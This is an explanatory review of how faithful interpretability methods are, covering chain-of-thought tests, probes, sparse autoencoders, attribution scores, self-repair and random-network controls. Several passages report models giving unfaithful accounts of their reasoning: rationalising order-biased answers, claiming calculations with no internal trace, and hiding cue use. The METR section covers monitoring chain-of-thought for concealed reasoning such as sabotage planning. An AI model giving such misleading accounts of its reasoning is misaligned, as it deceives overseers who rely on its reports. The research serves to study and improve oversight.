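| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04 |

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the two places are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the reversed one 126 times. Neither chain of thought mentions the order in which the question named the places, which was the only thing that had changed.

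These percentages are shares of all pairs, most of which gave no sign of bias, so they are not comparable with the hint scores, which are shares of only the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The low figures for reasoning models therefore don't mean that those models report their biases 99% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. Rewording a question may change which facts a model retrieves, and the text may then report those facts accurately. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because a probe could detect some of the bias in the hidden states before the reasoning began. However, a bias that a probe can detect may not have caused the answer. They call their measure "behavioural faithfulness" and say it is necessary but not sufficient for the text to match the internal computation.

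### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written chain of thought by altering the chain. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 chains per question. In one test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the assistant for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

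In one multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When "24%" was changed to "20%" in the reasoning, the result became 6%, which was not an option, and the model chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The answer clearly depended on the written reasoning in this case.

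The results varied widely between tasks. The middle columns below show how often the answer changed on average, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Task | Cut short | With a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
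| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model answered almost all the easy science questions correctly without writing out any reasoning first, so cutting the reasoning made little difference. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. How much a model relies on its written reasoning therefore doesn't show how much that reasoning improves its accuracy.

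Two more tests each ruled out one way the text might help regardless of its content. Replacing the chain with strings of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy about the same, so the model wasn't relying on a code in the wording.

Lanham and colleagues also found that reliance on the written reasoning rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this result came from a single family of models and may not hold for others. A model that can already solve a problem without reasoning will give the same answer even if its reasoning is deleted, so the test partly measures how hard the problem is for that model.

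If a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, that is also weak evidence that the chain of thought is unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly towards one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where the leaning was weak.

### When the edit changes the process

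Truncating or corrupting a chain of thought raises the same validity problem as perturbation methods. Lanham and colleagues found that long strings of dots in the input slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks, and they suggest that such strings may be outside the model's training distribution. A chain with one altered digit looks more normal, but the model may still process it differently from a chain it wrote itself.

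Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model's reasoning adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. Kang and colleagues changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". If the model computes its result from the written step, the next number should be 641. Averaged across the steps, the model wrote the result that followed from the altered number 39.3% of the time. When they altered the total that the model only had to copy into its answer, it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original answer otherwise.

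They then let the model continue writing after the edit, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand.

| What the model wrote after the edit | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3 |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3 |
| Used the error but gave the correct answer without explaining why | 13.3 |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the correct answer | 10.0 |

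One continuation of the last kind rewrote 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the right total in a way no one would choose. Such text clearly justifies an answer the model had already reached. The corrections are harder to interpret, because a model that had reached the answer another way could also use that answer to spot the error.

In most continuations, the model responded to the error introduced by the edit, so the test may not measure what the original step did. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues swapped the number inside the network instead of in the text. Swaps in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency and switch to another way of finding the sum, and that a swap in the middle layers happens too late to trigger this switch.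 If so, the 39.3% underestimates how much the model relies on its own unedited steps.

The experiment covers one simple kind of problem, and a swapped hidden state may itself be out of distribution. The result is still a reason for caution about edit tests in general, because an unchanged answer can mean that the text had no influence, that the model could also have reached the answer another way, or that the edit caused the model to stop using the text.

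### Comparing the words with the computation

Some researchers compare what a model writes with what they find inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the approximate sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it.

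This account came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. Anthropic also studied reasoning written before an answer. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that also appeared in the written reasoning. For the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps leading to it. However, Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the model may have done the calculation in a part that the method missed.

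*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of comparison for two-step questions. To name the country that the director of the film *Persona* came from, a model could first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. The researchers ask the model to explain its answer, extract the intermediate name from the explanation, and look for that name in the model's hidden states. They count the explanation as faithful if they find the name there.

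| Model | Correct answers (%) | Faithful when correct (%) | Faithful when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

An explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful, because the model may have used the wrong name that the explanation gives. For Gemma-2-2B, explanations of wrong answers were faithful more often than explanations of right ones. Like a successful probe, finding a name in the hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it. The method may also miss a name that the model does use. The framework's second version changes the activations linked to a concept and measures the effect, which is stronger evidence of influence.

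Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used sparse autoencoder features to test whether reasoning changes what happens inside a model. They ran two Pythia models on school mathematics problems, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and copied a few features from the reasoning run into the other run. This made the correct answer significantly more probable in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model. Prompting for reasoning can therefore produce useful internal states in the larger model, but they did not test whether the written sentences describe those states.

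Attribution scores can also be used to compare the prompt words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for over 85,000 answers from two Llama models, with five explanations for each answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a form of Integrated Gradients. With LIME, the best of the five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05, so explanations of the same answer can differ greatly in quality by this measure.

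Admoni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to prefer their more consistent explanations. Consistency rose without loss of accuracy, and the gain carried over to other sets of questions. But it didn't carry over between attribution methods, so a model trained to look consistent under LIME may look no more consistent under Integrated Gradients. Their version of LIME also fills gaps with padding tokens, so the doubts about that baseline apply to the training target. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the explanation is true, since a false claim about the word "windy" also depends on that word.

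### Informative without being complete

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that safety work rarely needs a complete account of how a model reached its answer. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks it can't do without one. A model that can use a clue such as "the answer is (A)" without writing anything has no need to mention it, but if the clue takes several steps to work out, the chain of thought should contain some of those steps.

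To test this, METR gave three models a clue to the answer of mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts. It replaced multiple-choice questions with ones that had whole-number answers, to rule out lucky guesses, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software log that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer without any reasoning. This probability was at least 99% for every clue taken from Anthropic's earlier tests, so the models could use those clues without writing anything.

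METR's results depend on what counts as faithful. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and a model writes that the idea came from a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. This is unfaithful under the strict definition, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, but it passes METR's relaxed definition because the text shows every major step of the calculation. Models often failed the strict test, even on complex clues. But among 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't use without reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

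METR also gave another language model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the first model's written reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the responses that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. Detection stayed at about 99% on average even for clues that needed no reasoning. The text can therefore reveal that something unusual happened even when it gives a false account of it. But because of the false positives, people would still have to check the flagged responses, as with a probe used as a detector.

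In METR's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt, which it calls "rather unnatural", to make models use them. Using a clue is only a stand-in for the harmful reasoning that METR wants to detect, such as planning sabotage. A task that needs long reasoning for one model may not need it for a more capable one. Researchers can also train a model to exploit a cue without ever mentioning it, as Singhal and Kumar did in *Believe it or Not*, so how informative a chain of thought is depends on the model's training.

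Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with ignored hints. It reported in the system card published with Claude Opus 4 that the model used planted hints much less often than earlier models had. In later system cards, Anthropic says it has no reliable measure of faithfulness for its recent models. Claude models still follow some hints, but there are fewer cases to score. Outside researchers have a further problem with many of the newest models, because the developers publish only a summary of the reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the original chain of thought may still have mentioned it.

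## Do the five failures have one cause?

Madsen and colleagues trace all five failures to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for its predictions. The fourth column of the table gives the condition they say each method violates. The other columns draw on the evidence about each method.

| Method | Claim people draw from it | Intervention that would test the claim | Violation, according to Guide Labs | How the failure shows | Partial repair |
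|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model uses the property | Change the property in the hidden state | Agreement | The output stays the same | Remove the probe's direction and compare with removing random directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's own units | Change one feature within its usual range | Agreement | A new random seed gives different features, and one feature can merge two properties | Include the reconstruction error and test the features in the original model |
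| Gradient | The score shows what removing an input would do | Remove the input | Agreement | The slope is near zero where the output has levelled off | Average the slope along a path, or measure a few removals exactly |
| Perturbation | The score shows how much an input matters | Remove the input in a way that training covered | Validity | The score changes with the replacement value | Train the model on masked inputs |
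| Chain of thought | The text gives the reasons for the answer | Remove a cause that the text omits | Agreement | The answer changes | Use tasks that the model can't do without writing, or compare the text with the internal computation |

### Does each method violate only one condition?

Madsen and colleagues write that each failure violates "one or both conditions", but they name only one condition per method. Several methods can violate either condition.

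Integrated Gradients is a gradient method, so it should fail on agreement, but it also depends on a baseline. Scorers A and B differ only on a review with neither word of praise. If the baseline is such a review, the Integrated Gradients scores for a review with both words would total 2 for a smooth version of A and 5 for a smooth version of B. The gap comes entirely from the scorers' outputs on a kind of review that never occurred in training, so this is a failure of validity.

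SHAP can fail in the opposite way, because even a valid baseline doesn't make its scores match the effect of removing one word.

For sparse autoencoders, edits as strong as those Jørgensen and Hansen used for steering can also break validity. An edit that stays in range may break it too. Setting one entry of the second film-review scorer's hidden state to 0 gave (0, 1, 1), a state that no review produces, although each entry was within its observed range. This edit is invalid under the general definition, which requires training to have covered the altered state. The rule that Madsen and colleagues give for edits to concepts only requires values to stay in range, so it allows the edit.

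Edited reasoning text may also be out of distribution, as when Kang and colleagues planted arithmetic errors that the model usually pointed out. But the model wrote the original chain normally, so an unnatural edit makes the test unreliable without making the chain less faithful. The same is true of removing a probe's direction. SHAP, however, calculates its scores from the interventions, so a bad intervention distorts the explanation itself.

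This difference explains much of the fourth column. Perturbation is the only one of the five methods that always intervenes on the model to build its explanation, so it can fail on validity first. The column is a reasonable guide to each method's most typical fault, but the claim that each method has only one violation doesn't hold.

### Training only for prediction

Standard training doesn't require a model to have representations that split into meaningful units, respond sensibly to missing inputs, or write reasoning that matches its computation. Madsen and colleagues argue that each post-hoc method assumes at least one of these properties, and they conclude that the failures "are not limitations of specific methods".

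The argument fits perturbation best, since training a model on masked inputs makes its response to a mask meaningful. But the vision transformer that Jain and colleagues tested handled missing patches sensibly without such training. A linear model trained only for prediction also has a gradient that exactly predicts the effect of removing any input feature. So training a model only for prediction doesn't guarantee that explanations of it will fail.

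It also doesn't accurately describe how developers train reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards those models for correct final answers. The argument still applies if we widen it to say that no part of training rewards text for describing the model's computation.

Some failures would remain however someone trained the model. Take the review with both "excellent" and "superb", and let s₁ and s₂ be any scores for the two words. Removing either word lowers the logit by 0 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the errors in the three predictions are

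|s₁|, |s₂| and |2 − s₁ − s₂|.

The three quantities inside the bars add up to 2, so at least one error must be 2/3 or more. The scores (2/3, 2/3) reach this limit, and no scoring formula can do better. The error comes from describing the scorer with one number per word when either word is enough. A developer could train a scorer in which the words' contributions add up, but that would be a different model.

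The mistake with probes doesn't depend on training either, because a probe on a model trained to be explainable would still measure only what can be decoded. Training only for prediction explains why nobody can guarantee in advance that a post-hoc explanation will be faithful, but explaining a particular failure requires looking at the method and the claim.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) proposes a different cause. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon was put in a brain scanner and shown photographs of people. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of statistical tests, so it found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

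The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher chooses which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations to allow, and how to measure error. The risk of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the model's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D is the measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The paper separates four ways in which this can go wrong.

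| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them | LIME's scores for a long text depend on which removals it happened to sample |
| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | One score per word, for a scorer that needs only one of two words |
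| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A probe that reads b and one that reads a + b both classify every training review correctly |
| Mismatch | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about | Decodability presented as use |

These categories lead to different remedies. When two sparse autoencoders find different features, training may have stopped at a poor solution, which is estimation error, or the data may allow several equally good solutions, which is non-identifiability. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, which suggests that estimation error caused some of the disagreement. More training wouldn't remove the remaining disagreement if the solutions were equally good.

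*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four and divides it into two types. In underspecification, the evidence doesn't constrain explanations enough, so many fit it. This mainly affects probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to allow fewer explanations, such as by limiting a probe's capacity. In overdetermination, the model contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects methods that ablate components, and the remedy is to test more kinds of intervention.

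The two diagnoses partly overlap. The questions in the risk formula correspond to the intervention family, and Madsen and colleagues agree that post-hoc attributions don't identify the quantities they are meant to measure. But the risk formula has no counterpart to validity, because a researcher may ask about any intervention. The two-condition definition of faithfulness also doesn't require an explanation to be unique.

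The five failures may instead be separate problems, each fixable by improving its own method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counters that many of the fixes, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. That is a good reason to share remedies, but it is weaker evidence of a shared cause. For example, limiting a probe's capacity doesn't affect how a classifier responds to a blacked-out patch of a brain scan.

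### Networks that compensate for damage

Researchers found one source of non-identifiability when they ablated parts of language models and later layers made up for some of the damage. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when someone ablates the component and later layers respond to the change. The total effect can be larger than the direct effect if the ablation also disrupts later layers, or smaller if those layers compensate for the loss.

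McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers and prompts in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for a baseball player's sport. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate this way because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

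Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text from the training data. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

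Possibly 30% of the repair involves no backup component. Before computing its logits, a language model divides the hidden state by a factor S that grows with the state's size. Ablating a head usually makes the state smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. With no other response, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

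Suppose the logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. In one head of a small Pythia model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros. Rescaling therefore makes some components look redundant even when no other component has compensated for them.

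Other repair does come from specific components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this behaviour to find backups by removing the main circuit, then looking for components that had little effect before but now matter.

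*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts self-repair as overdetermination, but in Mueller's terms much of it is preemption, because the backup does more only after the main component is ablated. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit an output to the layer that produces the effect in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is gone. A component's total effect includes this compensation and its direct effect does not, so a small total effect doesn't show that the component is idle in normal operation.

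### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can't check every possible explanation of a large model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked them all for networks small enough to search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and explained the network in two ways.

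In the first search, they listed every subnetwork, or circuit, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might run. It tested each place by copying activations from the run on one input into the run on another and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 minimal placements.

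The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As each hidden layer went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The first search's figures are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the denser circuits. No network tested had exactly one explanation of the first kind. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve this either.

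Some of the 45,543 explanations may differ only in cases that never occur. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit. One labels the output neuron "not p" and another labels it "q and not p", where p and q are the two neurons that feed it. These labels disagree only when p and q are both 0, which no input produces. The paper counts them as different algorithms, but running the network could not show which is right. Other explanations differ more, because they place the same computation in different neurons.

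Such large numbers seem to depend on spare capacity, since the count fell as one network was trained to compute more gates at once, up to about four. Language models have to perform many more tasks, but they are also far larger, and nobody can repeat the full count on them. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least that many.

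### Faithful by both conditions but not unique

Two contradictory explanations can both meet agreement and validity. Suppose every training review contains either both "excellent" and "superb" or neither, and the scorer's logit is 2 · min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if not. The only valid removal takes out both words, which lowers the logit by 2. The scores (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all predict that drop exactly. The first gives all the credit to "excellent" and the second to "superb", yet both are faithful under the Guide Labs definition, even at a tolerance of zero.

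Removing one word would show that (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both wrong, but this intervention is invalid because reviews with only one of the words never occurred in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the general rule for cases in which some explanation answers every question exactly. Removing questions can enlarge the set of explanations that do so, but can never shrink it. A stricter standard of validity removes questions, so it can leave more rival explanations that fit.

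The paper's example shows the same tension inside a network. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal entries u and v both copy it, and the output is 1 if either entry is 1. A circuit keeps some entries and sets the others to 0. Keeping only u, only v, or both gives the right output for every input. Preferring smaller circuits leaves two candidates, u alone and v alone. Because u and v play identical roles, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

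Setting u to 1 when X is 0 makes the model output 1, but the circuit that keeps only v predicts 0. Setting v to 1 instead rules out the circuit that keeps only u in the same way. Only the circuit with both entries predicts every result. However, the network never has u = 1 and v = 0 without intervention. Each value is within its usual range, so the Guide Labs rule for edits to concepts would allow the test, but a standard applied to the whole hidden state would not.

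### Interchangeable neurons in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for rival explanations in real language models by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. The questions had two steps. In one, the answer is "Scar" and the intermediate step is "Simba", the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate name in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

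A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and a few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did this had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Of the questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. A researcher who found only one subset might report it as the neurons responsible.

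These results show that editing either subset can change an answer, but not that two pathways each produce the original answer. If editing either subset is enough to lose "Scar", the model needs both intact to give that answer. Some of the effect is also general disruption, since activations from an unrelated question substantially weakened the original answer too. Rival subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

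### Is there one true explanation?

Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. They can point out that rival explanations often pass only because the tests are weak. In the example with u and v, adding one more kind of intervention ruled out all but one circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving any component out.

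Some competing interpretations are compatible with realism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so one circuit has several correct interpretations, including the circuit itself. Similarly, a program's source code and a description of it in words can both be accurate. Méloux and colleagues avoided such differences by fixing the goal and type of explanation in advance, and still found conflicting explanations.

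*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, though it doesn't reject realism. Current scores may not provide that evidence. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) built pairs of equally large circuits in which the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better standard faithfulness score.

A pragmatist asks only that an explanation be useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with a dispute over a method that edits part of a hidden state. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that such edits can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. One of the replies from Wu and colleagues (2024) was that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical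 predictions but assume different underlying quantities.

The pragmatist's position is strong as long as people use an explanation only for the questions it was successfully tested on. The scores (2, 0) are fine for predicting the effect of removing both words of praise. But a writer who used them to decide which single word to cut would expect to lose 2 points by cutting "excellent" and none by cutting "superb", when cutting either word alone changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a broadly pragmatic view, but recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, so that users can see where the explanations differ.

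How much this matters in practice depends on whether rival explanations behave alike, and the evidence conflicts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs used to find circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The second result means that if an auditor has to file one circuit as the explanation of a model's behaviour, reasonable choices made before the analysis can change the predictions drawn from that circuit.

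## How can a particular explanation be tested?

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation of it without settling which method is best in general. The explanation implies predictions about interventions, which can be checked by running them. For a set of scores, the test takes five steps.

1. State the claim and the interventions it covers, and check whether the model's training covered the altered inputs.
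2. Predict the effect of each intervention from the scores alone.
3. Run the model with each intervention and record the change in output.
4. Measure the error for each intervention as well as on average.
5. Repeat the test with a control, such as the same scores assigned to the wrong inputs.

A researcher has to state the claim before testing it because the same score can support several claims. "The word 'excellent' matters" could mean that deleting the word would lower the logit, or that inserting it into another review would raise the logit. Researchers can choose interventions that favour a preferred explanation, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks them to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Hint tests apply the same steps to a chain of thought that omits a hint. The omission implies that the answer would be the same without the hint.

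### The test on the toy scorer

Suppose the claim is about deleting one or both words of praise from the review that contains "excellent", "superb" and the director's name. Integrated Gradients gives these three inputs the scores (1, 1, 0), and gradient times input gives them (0, 0, 0).

| Removed | Observed drop | Integrated Gradients predicts | Error | Gradient times input predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
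| "excellent" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average error | | | 2/3 | | 2/3 |

The two methods have the same average error but fail on opposite cases. The gradient is more reliable for predicting the effect of cutting one word, and Integrated Gradients is more reliable for checking whether the rating depends on praise at all.

The two methods tie because both reach the lowest possible average error. For any two scores, the three errors add up to at least 2, so the average can't be below 2/3. Many other scores also reach this minimum, including (2, 0, 0), so the average can't rank any of these. The average also depends on how often each intervention occurs. If a fraction w of the removals take out both words, the average error is 1 − w for Integrated Gradients and 2w for the gradient, and these are equal only when w is 1/3.

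The control shows another weakness of this test. If we swap two of the Integrated Gradients scores, so that "superb" gets 0 and the director's name gets 1, the predictions for the three removals become 1, 0 and 1, and the average error is still 2/3. The real scores do no better than the swapped ones, which credit a name the scorer ignores, because the test never removes the name. If we add that removal, which has no effect, the average error falls to 1/2 for the real scores and rises to 3/4 for the swapped ones.

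### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control changes the network instead of the scores. The researcher runs the whole method again on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any result must come from the data, the architecture or the method itself.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this control well known in 2018 through their work on saliency maps. They found that the maps could still look plausible after the network's weights had been randomised, so a person judging them by eye would have accepted them as explanations of a network that had lost everything it learned in training.

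In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), training them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the average and spread of each weight matrix. In another, they also kept the trained embeddings. A third used the model's actual weights before training. They also ran the trained model with a fresh random embedding for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

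Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, described 100 features sampled from each SAE. It was then given texts with some words marked and had to judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones.

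The features themselves differed between trained and untrained networks. In an untrained network, one feature's strongest activations were all on the word "trainers" and another's were all on "papers". Single-word features like these are easy to describe, so they score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Some features of trained models responded to many different words and were still easy to describe, as we would expect of a feature for an idea. The standard score missed this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

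*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs the control on probes, with 100 random networks for each comparison. Two of its three experiments use BERT. The third probes Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. Its random networks kept the trained embeddings.

| What the probe predicts | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Every layer does much better | No layer is statistically distinguishable |
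| Part of speech | Middle layers do best | Only the middle layers are better |
| Location of a place | The embeddings alone do much better | The last layers are clearly better |

In the location experiment, a probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. With trained layers it stayed slightly higher, and the final gap was about 25 standard deviations. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would attribute geographic information to the network's layers when most of it was already in the embeddings.

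The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger test might have shown a difference.

### How many random networks?

Let B be the number of random networks. The test counts how many of them score at least as high as the trained network and computes

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

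A small p means that a score this high would be unusual for a network that had learned nothing. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when none of them scores as high as the trained one. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Once it is first, a larger lead doesn't make p any smaller. The smallest p is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

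A researcher who tests many layers needs more random networks for comparison. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives about 0.0042. No result based on 100 random networks can pass that threshold, and the researcher would need at least 239. Without the correction, at least one layer of an untrained BERT would pass about 46% of the time if the tests are independent.

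*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that when the control randomises all the weights, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". Its own guarantee is weaker, because a test at the 0.05 level still lets through up to one in twenty false findings.

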